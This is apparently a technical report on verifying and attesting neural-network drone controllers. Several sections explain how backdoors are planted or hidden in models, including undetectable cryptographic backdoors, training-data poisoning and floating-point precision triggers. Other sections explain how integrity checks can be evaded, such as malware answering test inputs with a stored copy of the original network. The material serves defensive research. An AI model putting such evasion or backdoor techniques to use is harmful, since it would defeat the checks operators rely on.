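| Poisoned | 43–77% | 100% |
| Four weights altered | 9–27% | 100% |
| Unaltered | 23–74% | 100% |

In a separate test on one network, five recordings were also enough to detect every change of a single bit in an early layer.

At the stated threshold, an unaltered network should cause a false alarm about once in 100,000 checks, however many recordings the customer makes. With three recordings, the actual rate was 26% to 77%, which suggests that the recordings did not meet the test's assumptions. With five recordings, there were no false alarms in 400 checks, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%. At that rate, a drone checked before each of ten daily flights could have a false alarm about once every two weeks.

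Michscan needs a template for each individual chip, and a new one after every update. It also needs equipment that samples the voltage 96 million times per second, which is practical on a workbench but adds cost and weight to a small aircraft. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish an attack from a failing component or a change in the environment. Because the input is fixed, malware could also keep a copy of the original network and use it whenever that input appeared. They did not test this attack.

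### Test inputs and watermarks

Other checks test what the network computes. Paul and Zuzak describe two that use test inputs. In one, the network's owner supplies inputs called sensitive samples, and the user compares the values that reach the last layer with the expected ones. The other, AID, uses inputs close to the boundary between two answers, where a small change in the weights is likely to change the result. Both require someone with full access to the network to create the inputs, which may reveal details the owner wants to hide.

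A controller should be easier to test than a classifier because its outputs are numbers. The verifier can compare four thrusts digit by digit and detect changes that would be too small to alter a classifier's label. At 0.3 ms per inference, twenty test inputs would take 6 ms, about as long as hashing the weights. But a weight has no effect on the output if it leads only to neurons whose sums stay negative, so a few inputs can miss an altered weight that a hash would detect. As with Michscan, malware can also pass the test by using a stored copy of the original network to answer.

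A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner trains into a network. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses watermarks to make sure that a device runs only language models approved by its manufacturer. It slightly adjusts the weights so that, on a secret set of inputs, each layer's output contains a string of bits specific to the device. After every 100 words or word fragments the model generates, protected software picks a few layers at random and checks their bits. If any bit is wrong, the model stops.

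The models AttestLLM checks have 1 to 15 billion parameters and run on an eight-core processor with 16 GB of memory, tens of thousands of times as much memory as the microcontrollers in this report have. Repeatedly hashing every weight in models this large would be slow, so AttestLLM checks only a sample. With these checks, generating text took 8% to 9% longer on average. In tests, every layer of the watermarked models passed, and no layer of the unmarked models did.

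Sampling makes detection a matter of chance. If an attacker alters t of n layers and each round checks k of them, the chance of escaping r rounds is

P = [C(n − t, k) / C(n, k)]ʳ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. With 36 layers, four of them altered and four checked per round, the attacker escapes one round with a probability of 61% and ten rounds with 0.7%. A flipped bit affects only one layer, however. By the same formula, it would escape ten rounds 31% of the time, even if the check always recognised the altered layer.

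A watermark that survives small changes to the weights is useful for proving who made a model, but it can also survive a small attack and leave it undetected. Paul and Zuzak mention fragile watermarks, which retraining destroys, as an alternative for checking integrity. Zhang and colleagues tested models with four or all layers retrained, but did not report tests with single altered weights. They also assume that the operating system correctly reports changes to the memory that holds the model, an assumption that most designs for microcontrollers avoid. For a controller of a few kilobytes, a hash covers every weight without retraining the model or sampling its layers.

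## Can an unaltered, approved network still act wrongly?

A drone can crash although every byte of its controller matches the approved version. Let f be the function that the operator approved, g the function that the drone computes, and X the set of all inputs the drone will meet. At best, attestation establishes that

g = f

Safety requires that

f(x) is acceptable for every x in X

The operator can know that g = f without knowing whether f is safe. If the operator had approved a network that always commands full thrust, the drone would pass attestation and then fly into the ceiling.

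Hand-written controllers can also act wrongly when unaltered and approved, but engineers can reduce this risk by reading the code before they approve it. A network has no line of code that sets a limit such as maximum tilt, because almost every weight influences almost every command.

Engineers can test the network, but only on a tiny share of its possible inputs. The largest policies that Cao and colleagues timed take twelve inputs. Testing every combination of ten values per input would require 10¹² runs, which would take about eight years on their chip at 256 µs per run. A server would be much faster, but with a hundred values per input the number of runs rises to 10²⁴.

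### Conditions the training did not cover

Training adjusts the weights so that the network does well on the training examples, but it does little to constrain the output far from them. Suppose the quadrotor's network was trained in simulated winds of up to 5 m/s. A 12 m/s gust behind a building produces combinations of tilt and speed that never occurred in training, and the network's commands may be poor.

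A change of surroundings can make an unaltered network less accurate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that Eraşcu and Postovan contributed in 2023. They trained the networks to recognise German traffic signs and also tested them on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only types of sign that Germany has too. The most accurate network recognised 96.5% of the German signs, 88.2% of the Belgian ones and 81.5% of the Chinese ones. Its weights, and therefore its hash, were the same in all three tests.

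A controller's errors can also compound, because each command affects the next input. A poor motor command can push the aircraft into an even less familiar state, where the next command is likely to be worse, whereas a classifier that misreads one sign can still read the next one correctly.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. Training against such inputs, called adversarial examples, has reduced the problem without removing it. One network in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification programs, was trained to resist small changes and classified 83.5% of 10,000 test photographs correctly. A verification program proved that 66.0% of the photographs would still be classified correctly if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255, and it ran out of time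 on 6.6%. The network classified the other 11% or so correctly but misclassified a nearly identical version of each.

Attackers can look for a controller's worst case in the same way. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that analyse neural controllers together with the machines they control. In one test case, a network flies a simple model of an aeroplane. Three tools each found a permitted starting state from which the aircraft broke its limits. When all six starting speeds and angles were at their maximum, the aircraft did so within 0.7 s.

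Random tests can easily miss such a state. If the aircraft failed only when all six values were in the top tenth of their ranges, one random start in a million would reveal the problem. An attacker who knows the network can search for the dangerous state and then try to push the aircraft into it.

Spoofing a sensor can cause a crash even if the network responds correctly to every reading. Suppose the quadrotor holds an altitude of 2 m using an optical sensor that measures the distance to the ground, and an attacker's light source adds 2 m to each reading. The network receives a reading of 4 m and reduces thrust, as it should at 4 m, so the aircraft descends until it hits the ground. Other sensors are vulnerable in different ways. For example, sound at a gyroscope's resonant frequency can make it report rotation that is not happening.

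Attestation would not detect the attack, because the software is intact and the reading comes from the right pin. Even data-flow attestation would only let the verifier recompute the commands that brought the drone down. To detect the attack, the drone or the verifier has to compare the reading with other evidence, such as air pressure or measured acceleration.

### Behaviour planted in training

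A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A dishonest supplier could train the quadrotor's network to fly well but to cut the motors when the target position ends in certain digits. If the operator approves this network, every drone that carries it will pass attestation.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are practically impossible to find. In their setting, a client pays a provider to train a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. The provider keeps a secret key that lets it change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no algorithm with realistic computing power can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

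One backdoor construction works for any model but assumes that the client can only run the classifier, not inspect it. The provider adds a check that treats part of the input, such as the least significant digits, as a digital signature and reverses the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Finding an input on which the altered and original models differ would mean forging a signature, so the backdoor stays hidden as long as the signature scheme is secure. Even someone who has seen several inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot make a new one.

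A client who reads the weights might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed two further backdoors that withstand full inspection, for simple models whose hidden units use random numbers. The provider runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing those random numbers. A client who sees the data, the finished model and even the random numbers still cannot detect the backdoor.

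These proofs rely on problems that cryptographers believe are hard to solve. For random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen waves, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For networks with one hidden layer of random neurons, the problem is to find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

The theorem applies less directly to a small flight controller. It concerns classifiers, and its guarantees become meaningful only when the hidden problem is large. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, but the controller's twelve four-byte inputs total 48, so the signature would not fit into one control step. A policy of 1,604 numbers also has little room for the arithmetic needed to check a signature.

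An attacker may not need cryptographic strength to hide a trigger from random testing. If the trigger requires three inputs to each fall within a particular thousandth of their range, random tests will hit it about once in a billion runs.

An attacker with less access has fewer ways to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers someone who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on a certain number of these examples teaches the network to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot use a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, because the network could not learn it either.

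Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn and both failed when it was hard. The result does not help a defender who has no examples of the trigger, and it does not apply when the supplier controls the random numbers or writes the weights directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

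Since detection can fail, the 2022 paper also describes defences that do not need it. The operator could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the provider followed the agreed procedure. This works if the provider contributes only computing power, but is harder if the operator also relies on the provider's expertise. The operator could also train the finished network a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive that.

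Another defence adds random noise to the input before the network sees it, which may destroy the trigger. The operator has to know how large a change the trigger makes, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that still works despite it. Combining several noisy runs also takes time, and seven runs of the 256 µs policy would take 1.8 ms of the quadrotor's 2 ms step.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that for some tasks a defender can provably weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor. Their techniques build on random self-reducibility, which means that the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for random inputs. If the correct function is linear, for example, then for any r

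f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The defender picks r at random and runs the network on x + r and on r, but never on x. If each input looks random on its own, a trigger in x never reaches the network. If the network is wrong on at most 1% of random inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time.

The defender has to know that the correct answers follow such a rule, but does not need to see the weights. Correct thrust commands for a quadrotor are not a linear function of its state, and nobody has shown that they follow another suitable rule.

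### Proving the network safe before approving it

Proponents of attestation can reasonably reply that if engineers first prove that f(x) is acceptable for every x in X, and attestation then shows that g = f, the drone's commands are acceptable too. Neural-network verification aims to provide the proof about f.

An example network has one input and two hidden neurons, a and b. The input x is the aircraft's tilt on a scale from 0 to 1, and the output u is a correction that must not exceed 2.5.

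a = max(0, 2x + 1)

b = max(0, 2x − 1)

u = a − b

To compute interval bounds, the verification program passes a whole range of inputs through the network. If x lies between 0 and 1, then a lies between 1 and 3, and b between 0 and 1. Combining the largest a with the smallest b gives an upper bound on u of 3 − 0 = 3. This exceeds the limit, but no single x gives both a = 3 and b = 0. The bound is too loose to show whether u can exceed the limit, so the program splits the range of x and repeats the calculation on each part.

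| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Bounds on u | Is u ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | Undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | Undecided |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | Proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 2.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2.5 | Proved |

The three proved ranges cover every x from 0 to 1, which testing individual values could not do. The work of proving this can grow very quickly with network size. Each hidden neuron of this type is either zero or active, so 64 of them allow up to 2⁶⁴ combinations. The best tools reduce the splitting by tracking how each neuron depends on the input.

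A complete proof also covers inputs that contain a trigger, so nobody has to find the backdoor. This is consistent with the 2022 theorem. A fast verification program that approved networks without backdoors and never approved backdoored ones would detect backdoors, which the theorem rules out for the networks it covers. For those networks, any fast program that gives no wrong answers must therefore leave networks without backdoors undecided. A slower program may still succeed, and its running time may be acceptable for a controller with a few dozen neurons.

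### How large a controller can engineers verify?

VNN-COMP tests verification tools on networks in isolation. The July 2026 round included 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 trained parameters. When researchers first tried to verify these networks in 2017, some checks took days and others never finished. The 2026 round allowed about two minutes per check. Other control problems used networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, about the size of the quadrotor policies in this report. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million.

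The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the 3,373 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,182, leaving about 6% unsettled. But verification tools have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted one result from the winner that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 94 from the tool in fourth place. A false proof could put an unsafe network on the list of approved software. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that separate software can check.

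The tools in ARCH-COMP analyze the whole control loop, because bounding a single command does not show that an aircraft will stay in the air. They start with a range of states, bound the network's commands over that range, use the equations of motion to bound every state the machine could reach next, and repeat. All the controllers had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers.

One of them has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the same layer sizes as in the MonoRace racing drone, and flies a simulated quadrotor. It has to bring the aircraft to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m within 5 s, from any starting position within 0.4 m of the origin along each axis. A tool called CORA proved that it does so in 33 s of computation, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only for starting ranges 100 times narrower.

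This simulated quadrotor updates its commands ten times a second, so the 5 s proof covers 50 control steps. At 500 Hz, it would have to cover 2,500. Sasaki and colleagues warn that frequent steps can make the bounds looser. In a pole-balancing task at 50 Hz, CORA succeeded only after the four starting ranges were each shrunk to 40% of their original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting states. The quadrotor's equations don't include wind or sensor noise, so the proof would not cover the gust behind the building.

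The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 s to verify a network trained the standard way, on single states, and 2.3 s to verify one trained on whole ranges of states.

Verification can fail even when the network is not at fault. Another ARCH-COMP problem uses nine small networks to advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. The aircraft must stay more than 100 ft above or below another aircraft for the next ten seconds. The tools found violations when the aircraft started out descending at 25.5 ft/s. But if it starts at that rate from 129 ft above the other aircraft, no network could meet the specification, because even the strongest climb the rules allow leaves it only 99.5 ft above after two seconds.

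### When the chip computes something else

Verification tools usually analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. The chip rounds after most operations, so it computes a slightly different function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that an attacker can make the difference arbitrarily large.

Their simplest trick uses the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

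The exact value of (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1. Eight-byte ("double-precision") arithmetic gives this answer, but four-byte ("single-precision") arithmetic gives 0 because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. The output of a neuron that does this calculation therefore depends on which kind of arithmetic the device uses, and that output can switch on a backdoor.

Szász and colleagues built such neurons into a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11% of digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. They tested eight verification methods in ten configurations, and none reliably detected the backdoor. An operator could verify this network on a server, install it on a single-precision chip and attest it successfully, and it would still misread nearly every digit.

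The order in which numbers are added can also trigger a backdoor, because rounding makes the result depend on that order. All the methods missed the hardest backdoor of this kind, although it did not activate in any of the eight environments where the researchers ran it.

*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) notes that engineers mostly verify networks on ordinary computers and then deploy them on embedded hardware with different arithmetic. It describes the existing remedies as far too inefficient for practical use. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) gives a more encouraging result: for the usual kind of specification, verifying a network with limited-precision numbers is in the same class of difficulty as verifying one with exact numbers. That class describes how the work grows with size, so a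 practical tool could still be slow, though a large slowdown might be tolerable for a policy with 1,604 trained numbers.

Microcontrollers also have an advantage here because a single-core chip running fixed compiled code normally adds numbers in the same order every time, while the order on a graphics processor can vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues point out that interval bounds remain valid for the deployed network if the tool that computes them follows the device's exact order, precision and rounding rules.

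### What the hash has to cover

For a proof to carry over to the drone, attestation has to cover everything that the proof assumes about the computation.

| What to attest | Why the proof depends on it |
|---|---|
| Weights and constants as stored on the chip | Storing them in fewer bits changes their values |
| Compiled inference code, including its library | It fixes the precision and order of the operations |
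| Input scaling, output scaling and limits | They are part of the path from sensor readings to motor commands |
| Adjustable settings | A different thrust coefficient changes the effect of every command |
| Code that sets the processor's rounding mode | Different rounding can change the result |
| Chip model | Different hardware may carry out the same operation differently |

One firmware hash can cover all of these except separately stored settings and the chip model. The chip model has to come from an identifier such as the one in a PSA token. A hash of the source code would not be enough, because a compiler may combine or reorder operations. For the same reason, engineers should verify the numbers and instructions in the finished firmware rather than the file produced by training.

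The drone's evidence cannot show what has been proved about its firmware, so whoever approves the firmware has to keep a signed record linking its hash to the proved property, the input range X and the aircraft model used in the proof. If the operator later attaches a heavier camera, the hash still matches, but the proof assumed a lighter aircraft. The proof also stops applying when a gust pushes the drone outside X, unless a safety filter can detect this and take over.

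## What can be attested when the controller changes after approval?

A reference value describes the controller as it was when it was approved, but some controllers are supposed to change afterward. The manufacturer may send out a new version, or the device may train its network further on its own data. A network may also carry information from one control step to the next, so it acts differently even though its weights stay the same.

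| Change | What happens to the reference value | What the verifier can still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Signed update | The manufacturer issues a new one and the verifier withdraws the old one | Which approved version the device holds |
| Training on the device | The training code keeps its value, but nobody can know the new weights' value in advance | That approved code produced the weights from recorded data |
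| Internal state | Code and weights keep their values, but the state has none | That only approved code changed the state since a known starting point |

### Signed updates

Attestation works best when the controller changes through a signed update. The verifier receives the new reference value before the first drone installs the new firmware, accepts both versions during the changeover, and then withdraws the old value. If the old value remained valid, an attacker could reinstall the old release and still pass attestation.

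Weights that come in a separate file work only with matching scaling code, so the manufacturer's signature should cover the weights together with the version of the code they fit.

Retraining also invalidates more of the original approval than an ordinary patch does. A patch to the landing routine usually leaves the rest of the program unchanged, whereas an hour of extra training can change every weight and therefore every command. The verifier can use the signature to check who released the new weights, but not whether anyone repeated the tests.

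### Why ordinary proofs do not cover training

If 100 drones retrain after each day's flying, they produce 36,500 new sets of weights in a year. The verifier cannot list these in advance, but it could request proof from each drone that the approved training program produced its weights.

In *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) explain why an ordinary proof of execution is not enough. They study federated learning, in which a server sends a shared network to many devices, and each device trains it on private data and returns only the new weights. A compromised device can poison the shared network by sending forged results.

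Training depends on two things that ordinary proofs leave out:

- **Outside inputs.** The server supplies the starting weights and the training settings. An ordinary proof covers a function that reads the device's own sensors, but it does not confirm that the function used the values the server sent.
- **Stored state.** The training data build up over many separate runs of the sensing code. An ordinary proof covers one run, so malware can edit the stored data between runs.

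If the stored data are public, the device can simply return them as output after each run, and the server can send them back, authenticated, as input to the next. Federated learning is designed to keep those data from the server, so the device has to protect them itself.

### Proofs of stateful execution

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes define a proof of stateful execution as evidence that a function F ran on the requested input I, started from the state that the last approved run left behind, and produced the output O. The server must learn nothing about the state beyond what O reveals. Their design, SLAPP, provides such proofs on ordinary chips with TrustZone-M. F runs in the Non-Secure World, and three small routines in the Secure World supervise it:

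1. The server sends F's name, the input I and a counter c, with a signature over H(F ‖ I ‖ c).
2. The routine Execute checks the signature and checks that c is higher than the last counter it accepted. It turns interrupts off and computes h = H(P ‖ F ‖ I ‖ c), where P is the whole Non-Secure program memory.
3. Execute starts F. Before F uses the stored state s, it passes s to the routine CheckState, which compares H(s) with the hash saved after the last approved run.
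4. F does its work and passes the new state to the routine SetState, which saves the new hash only if the earlier check succeeded.
5. F returns O. If the state check failed, Execute stops. Otherwise it computes σ = Sign(sk, H(h ‖ O)) with the device's private key sk and turns interrupts back on.
6. The server recomputes the hash from its own copy of P and checks the signature.

The proof σ is not computed from the state, so it reveals nothing about the private data. Execute stops only if F requested a check and the check failed, so a function that never calls CheckState would get a valid proof whatever its state. The server therefore has to inspect F's compiled code beforehand to confirm that F checks the state first, saves it last and never enables interrupts.

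Federated learning needs a chain of these proofs. A Setup run empties the dataset. Each Collect run reads the sensor once and adds the reading. A Train run then takes the server's weights W and repeats the step

W ← W − α∇L(W; D)

where D is the stored dataset, L measures the network's error on D, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Because each run starts by checking the hash that the previous one saved, the server knows that D contains only readings that the approved sensing code has taken since Setup. If malware edits the dataset in between, CheckState detects the change and the device cannot prove any training on it.

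### What the proofs cost

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes ran their prototype on a 110 MHz Cortex-M33 with 256 KB of Non-Secure program memory. They built it with three kinds of cryptography and timed a function that keeps a running total of sensor readings.

| Cryptography | Time per proof | Secure World code | Peak Secure World data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key (HMAC) | 0.67 s | 17.5 KB | 2.74 KB |
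| Conventional signature (ECDSA) | About 1 s | 35.0 KB | 3.29 KB |
| Quantum-resistant signature (SPHINCS+) | About 20 s | 24.5 KB | 9.22 KB |

Hashing the program memory takes about 96% of the attestation time when the device uses a shared key. If the device uses SPHINCS+ instead, signing takes so long that the size of the program has little effect on the total time.

An electricity meter recorded 120 hourly readings over five days and then trained a recurrent network with eight neurons to forecast the next hour's consumption. The Train run took 3.76 s with a shared key, of which 3.07 s was the training itself. Each Collect run took 0.68 s, so the 120 readings required about 82 s of processing spread over the five days.

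A simpler design than SLAPP would run the sensing and training code inside the Secure World. It would be about as fast, but for the electricity meter it would need 71.3 KB of Secure World program memory, compared with SLAPP's 17.4 KB, and 32 KB of secure working memory for training, compared with 4.7 KB. SLAPP's trusted code also stays the same when the developer changes the training method.

The prototype detected all six attacks its designers simulated, including edits to the dataset and to the finished weights. They argue for its security in prose and leave machine-checked proofs to future work.

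Each proved reading takes 0.68 s with interrupts off. That delay is harmless for an hourly meter reading, but the quadrotor would miss 340 control steps. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest locking memory, as other designs do, instead of turning interrupts off. A drone would also have to hash its program once before take-off rather than at every reading. Nobody has built this version, so for now a drone could prove that it trained correctly after landing, but not that it recorded its flight data correctly.

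### A proved history of the weights

Let W₀ be the weights that the operator approved and D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on the datasets from successive training periods. Each proof establishes one equation:

Wₖ₊₁ = Train(Wₖ, Dₖ)

An unbroken chain of valid proofs establishes by induction that the weights Wₖ came from W₀ through k runs of the approved training code, on data that the approved sensing code recorded. The claim holds for k = 0 because the operator approved W₀. If it holds for Wₖ and the next proof is valid, it also holds for Wₖ₊₁. If any proof is missing, the origin of all later weights is unknown.

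In federated learning, the server receives the updated weights Wₖ₊₁ and can hash them to get the device's next reference value. A drone that keeps its weights private could instead treat them as part of the protected state.

The same induction fails for safety. It would need a second step, which is that if the drone flies safely with Wₖ, it also flies safely with Wₖ₊₁ for any data its sensors might record. Training offers no such guarantee, as a controller with a single trained number w illustrates. Let w be the share of maximum thrust that the drone uses to hover, and let d be the share that it actually needed on its latest flight. Training moves w a tenth of the way towards d:

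w ← w − 0.1 × (w − d)

The empty drone needs half of its maximum thrust, so the approved value is 0.50. It then spends a week carrying parcels that weigh a fifth as much as it does, and every flight gives d = 0.60. After k updates,

w = 0.60 − 0.10 × 0.9ᵏ

which is 0.588 after 20 updates. When the drone next takes off empty and tries to hover, it produces about 18% more thrust than its weight and accelerates upwards at 1.7 m/s² until its other sensors correct the error. Every reading was authentic, the training code ran correctly, and all 20 proofs are valid.

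An attacker could get the same result by tying a weight to the drone, although nobody attacked this one. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude attacks on the hardware and on the surroundings that a sensor measures. A proof can show that a reading came from the sensor, but not that the reading represents the conditions in which the controller will later work.

Engineers can regain some assurance about behaviour by limiting what training may change or by retesting the weights after each training run. If the code keeps w between 0.45 and 0.55, the worst error in the example falls to 10% of the drone's weight, and engineers can analyze the whole range before approval. For retesting, the device could run the test itself as one more proved function, so that the verifier can confirm that the new weights passed. Retesting does not fix a test that was too weak for the original network.

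### Comparing devices with one another

In federated learning, the server can also compare the devices' results. Suppose five drones return 0.50, 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.90 for the same weight. The average is 0.58, but the median is 0.50, so using the median limits the effect of one bad result. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes recommend adding such robust averaging to SLAPP to reduce the harm from physical attacks. It works only while most devices are sound, and it can discount a result that is unusual for a good reason, as the 0.90 might be if it came from the only drone that works in the mountains.

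*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to avoid that mistake. Its system, Sentinel, checks how a device trained rather than how unusual its result looks. A recorder in TrustZone logs the path the training program takes and monitors its critical variables, such as the loaded data, the weights and the learning rate. The device signs this record together with its new weights and a fresh challenge. The server discards the update if the program left its permitted path or if anything other than the training steps changed one of those variables.

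Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 devices that learned to classify images. Attackers diverted the program to a malicious training routine or replaced the finished update to plant a hidden trigger in the shared network. The trigger worked in 8% to 71% of cases with plain averaging, depending on the dataset and the attack, and in 0.1% to 50% with FLTrust, the best statistical defence overall. It never worked with Sentinel, and the network stayed about as accurate.

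All of these attacks tampered with the running program, which Sentinel is designed to detect. Sentinel starts monitoring when the program loads the data, so it apparently cannot detect earlier falsification, whereas SLAPP also proves how the device collected the data. Zhang and colleagues state that Sentinel does not directly defend against attacks on sensors.

On a Raspberry Pi, Sentinel made training 9% to 20% slower and produced reports of 2 to 119 KB, which the server checked in under 7 ms. The training programs used 600 MB to 1.5 GB of memory, thousands of times as much as a microcontroller has.

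Device owners may also want evidence from the server. *Private Computation Space* (2026) describes federated learning for farms in which the server attests its software, so that farmers can check that it runs the published open-source program before their data reach it. This protects the farmers' privacy but gives the server no evidence about the farmers' devices.

### A network that adapts without changing its weights

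RAPTOR, the 2,084-parameter network that flew ten quadrotors, never trains after deployment. It adapts by updating a hidden state of 16 numbers at every step.

To train it, Eschmann and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different weights, sizes and motors, and trained a separate "teacher" network to fly each one. A single small network then learned to imitate all the teachers. Its input didn't identify the aircraft, so it had to infer this from how the aircraft responded to its commands.

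The ten real aircraft weighed between 32 g and 2.4 kg. Flying figures of eight, they deviated from the path by an average of 0.11 m when a lap took 10 s and 0.20 m when it took 5.5 s. On the Crazyflie, the error on the faster laps was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a network trained only for that aircraft. One aircraft recovered after a blow from below tilted it by more than 90°. When the researchers rested a tool on a flying quadrotor, it soon returned to its original height. The network also worked with a mixture of two-bladed and three-bladed propellers, which its training had not included.

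This flexibility means that two drones with identical hashes can respond differently to the same reading. The Crazyflie's motors can lift about 1.75 times its weight, so it needs 57% of its maximum thrust to hover. Another of the ten can lift about 3.9 times its weight and needs only 26%. A simplified controller with one number of memory, h, shows how the same weights can serve both. Let x be the target climbing speed minus the measured one, and u the thrust as a share of the maximum:

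h_new = h + 0.1x

u = h_new + 0.2x

The trained weights are 0.1 and 0.2. Both drones now read x = 0.1 m/s.

| Drone | h before | h after | Thrust u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazyflie | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Stronger drone | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Each command is right for the drone that receives it. If malware swapped the two values of h, the Crazyflie would get about half the thrust it needs and fall, while the stronger drone would get more than twice its weight in thrust and shoot upwards. The firmware and the weights would still match their reference values.

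Conventional controllers also have memory, and many keep a running total much like h. Their designers know what that total means and can limit it, but nobody assigned meanings to RAPTOR's 16 numbers.

*Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (Liu, Vale and colleagues, 2025) describes a related case, a 697-parameter network that steadies a quadrotor at about 400 Hz and has seven extra inputs that specify the task. With one setting of these inputs, the network turns the aircraft smoothly towards a target angle, and with another it makes abrupt corrections to recover from a fall. In 13 trials, the researchers switched the rotors off in flight for one to three seconds, and the network recovered the aircraft every time.

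Those seven inputs are easy to attest because the operator can approve a short list of permitted settings. The network also receives two numbers describing the aircraft, which a second small network estimates from the last 50 steps. A false value drops out of that history after 50 steps, but one in RAPTOR's hidden state can influence every later hidden state.

### Attesting, bounding or resetting the state

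RAPTOR's state takes up 64 bytes, so a drone could easily send it to the verifier, but the verifier could not judge it without knowing the inputs that produced it. A stateful proof would rule out tampering with the state between steps. SLAPP mentions that the Secure World can store the whole state instead of its hash, and with 64 bytes the check would then be a quick comparison. Such a proof would need a faster way to cover the program memory, which SLAPP hashes every time.

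An attacker who cannot overwrite the state may still be able to influence it. Eschmann and colleagues note that a sudden jump in the target speed looks to the network like an aircraft with impossibly strong motors. They trained the network on moving targets to reduce this problem, but note that abrupt jumps remain largely outside its training. Someone who can send a drone legitimate flight targets may therefore be able to distort the network's estimate of the drone's weight.

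Bounds on the state catch only some of these errors. If the state starts at zero, the type of recurrent layer that RAPTOR uses keeps each of its 16 numbers between −1 and 1, so any value outside that range indicates a fault or an attack. The linear formula that estimates the thrust-to-weight ratio from the state could support a stricter check. Its typical error in simulation was about 0.2, so if the operator knows that the ratio is 3.2 and the formula gives 2.0, the state is probably wrong. But the formula restricts only one combination of the 16 numbers, and an attacker could change the state in ways that leave the estimate the same.

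Immediately after a reset, the network's state has a known value that attestation can check against. RAPTOR's state starts at all zeros and returns to zero whenever the pilot activates the network. In one test, the network took control successfully when activated in mid-air at 4.5 m/s. Regular resets in flight therefore seem possible, and they would limit how long a corrupted state could last. However, each reset would also erase what the network has inferred about the aircraft it is flying, and nobody has tested repeated resets.

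Resets would also make a log of the network's inputs more useful, because the verifier could recompute the state starting from zeros. At RAPTOR's training rate of 100 steps per second, the log would come to 8.8 kB per second, which would just fit through CARAMEL's serial link.

### Rules for controllers that change

The EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to Cristal Standards' *Understand the new Essential Health and Safety Requirements under the Machinery Regulation*. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery that an independent body must assess. Two concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. Both apply only where the learned part performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot when a person comes near. Under Annex III, a self-evolving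 control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, warns that the term may cover much more than engineers assume. A network that trains on the device seems clearly to qualify. RAPTOR is a less clear case, because its behaviour adapts while its weights stay fixed. On the broadest reading, even a fixed network might count because training produced it. IBF Solutions reports that the European Commission planned to publish its official guide in the fourth quarter of 2026 and that draft chapters dated 18 October were already available.

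The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the initial assessment do not count as one. In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

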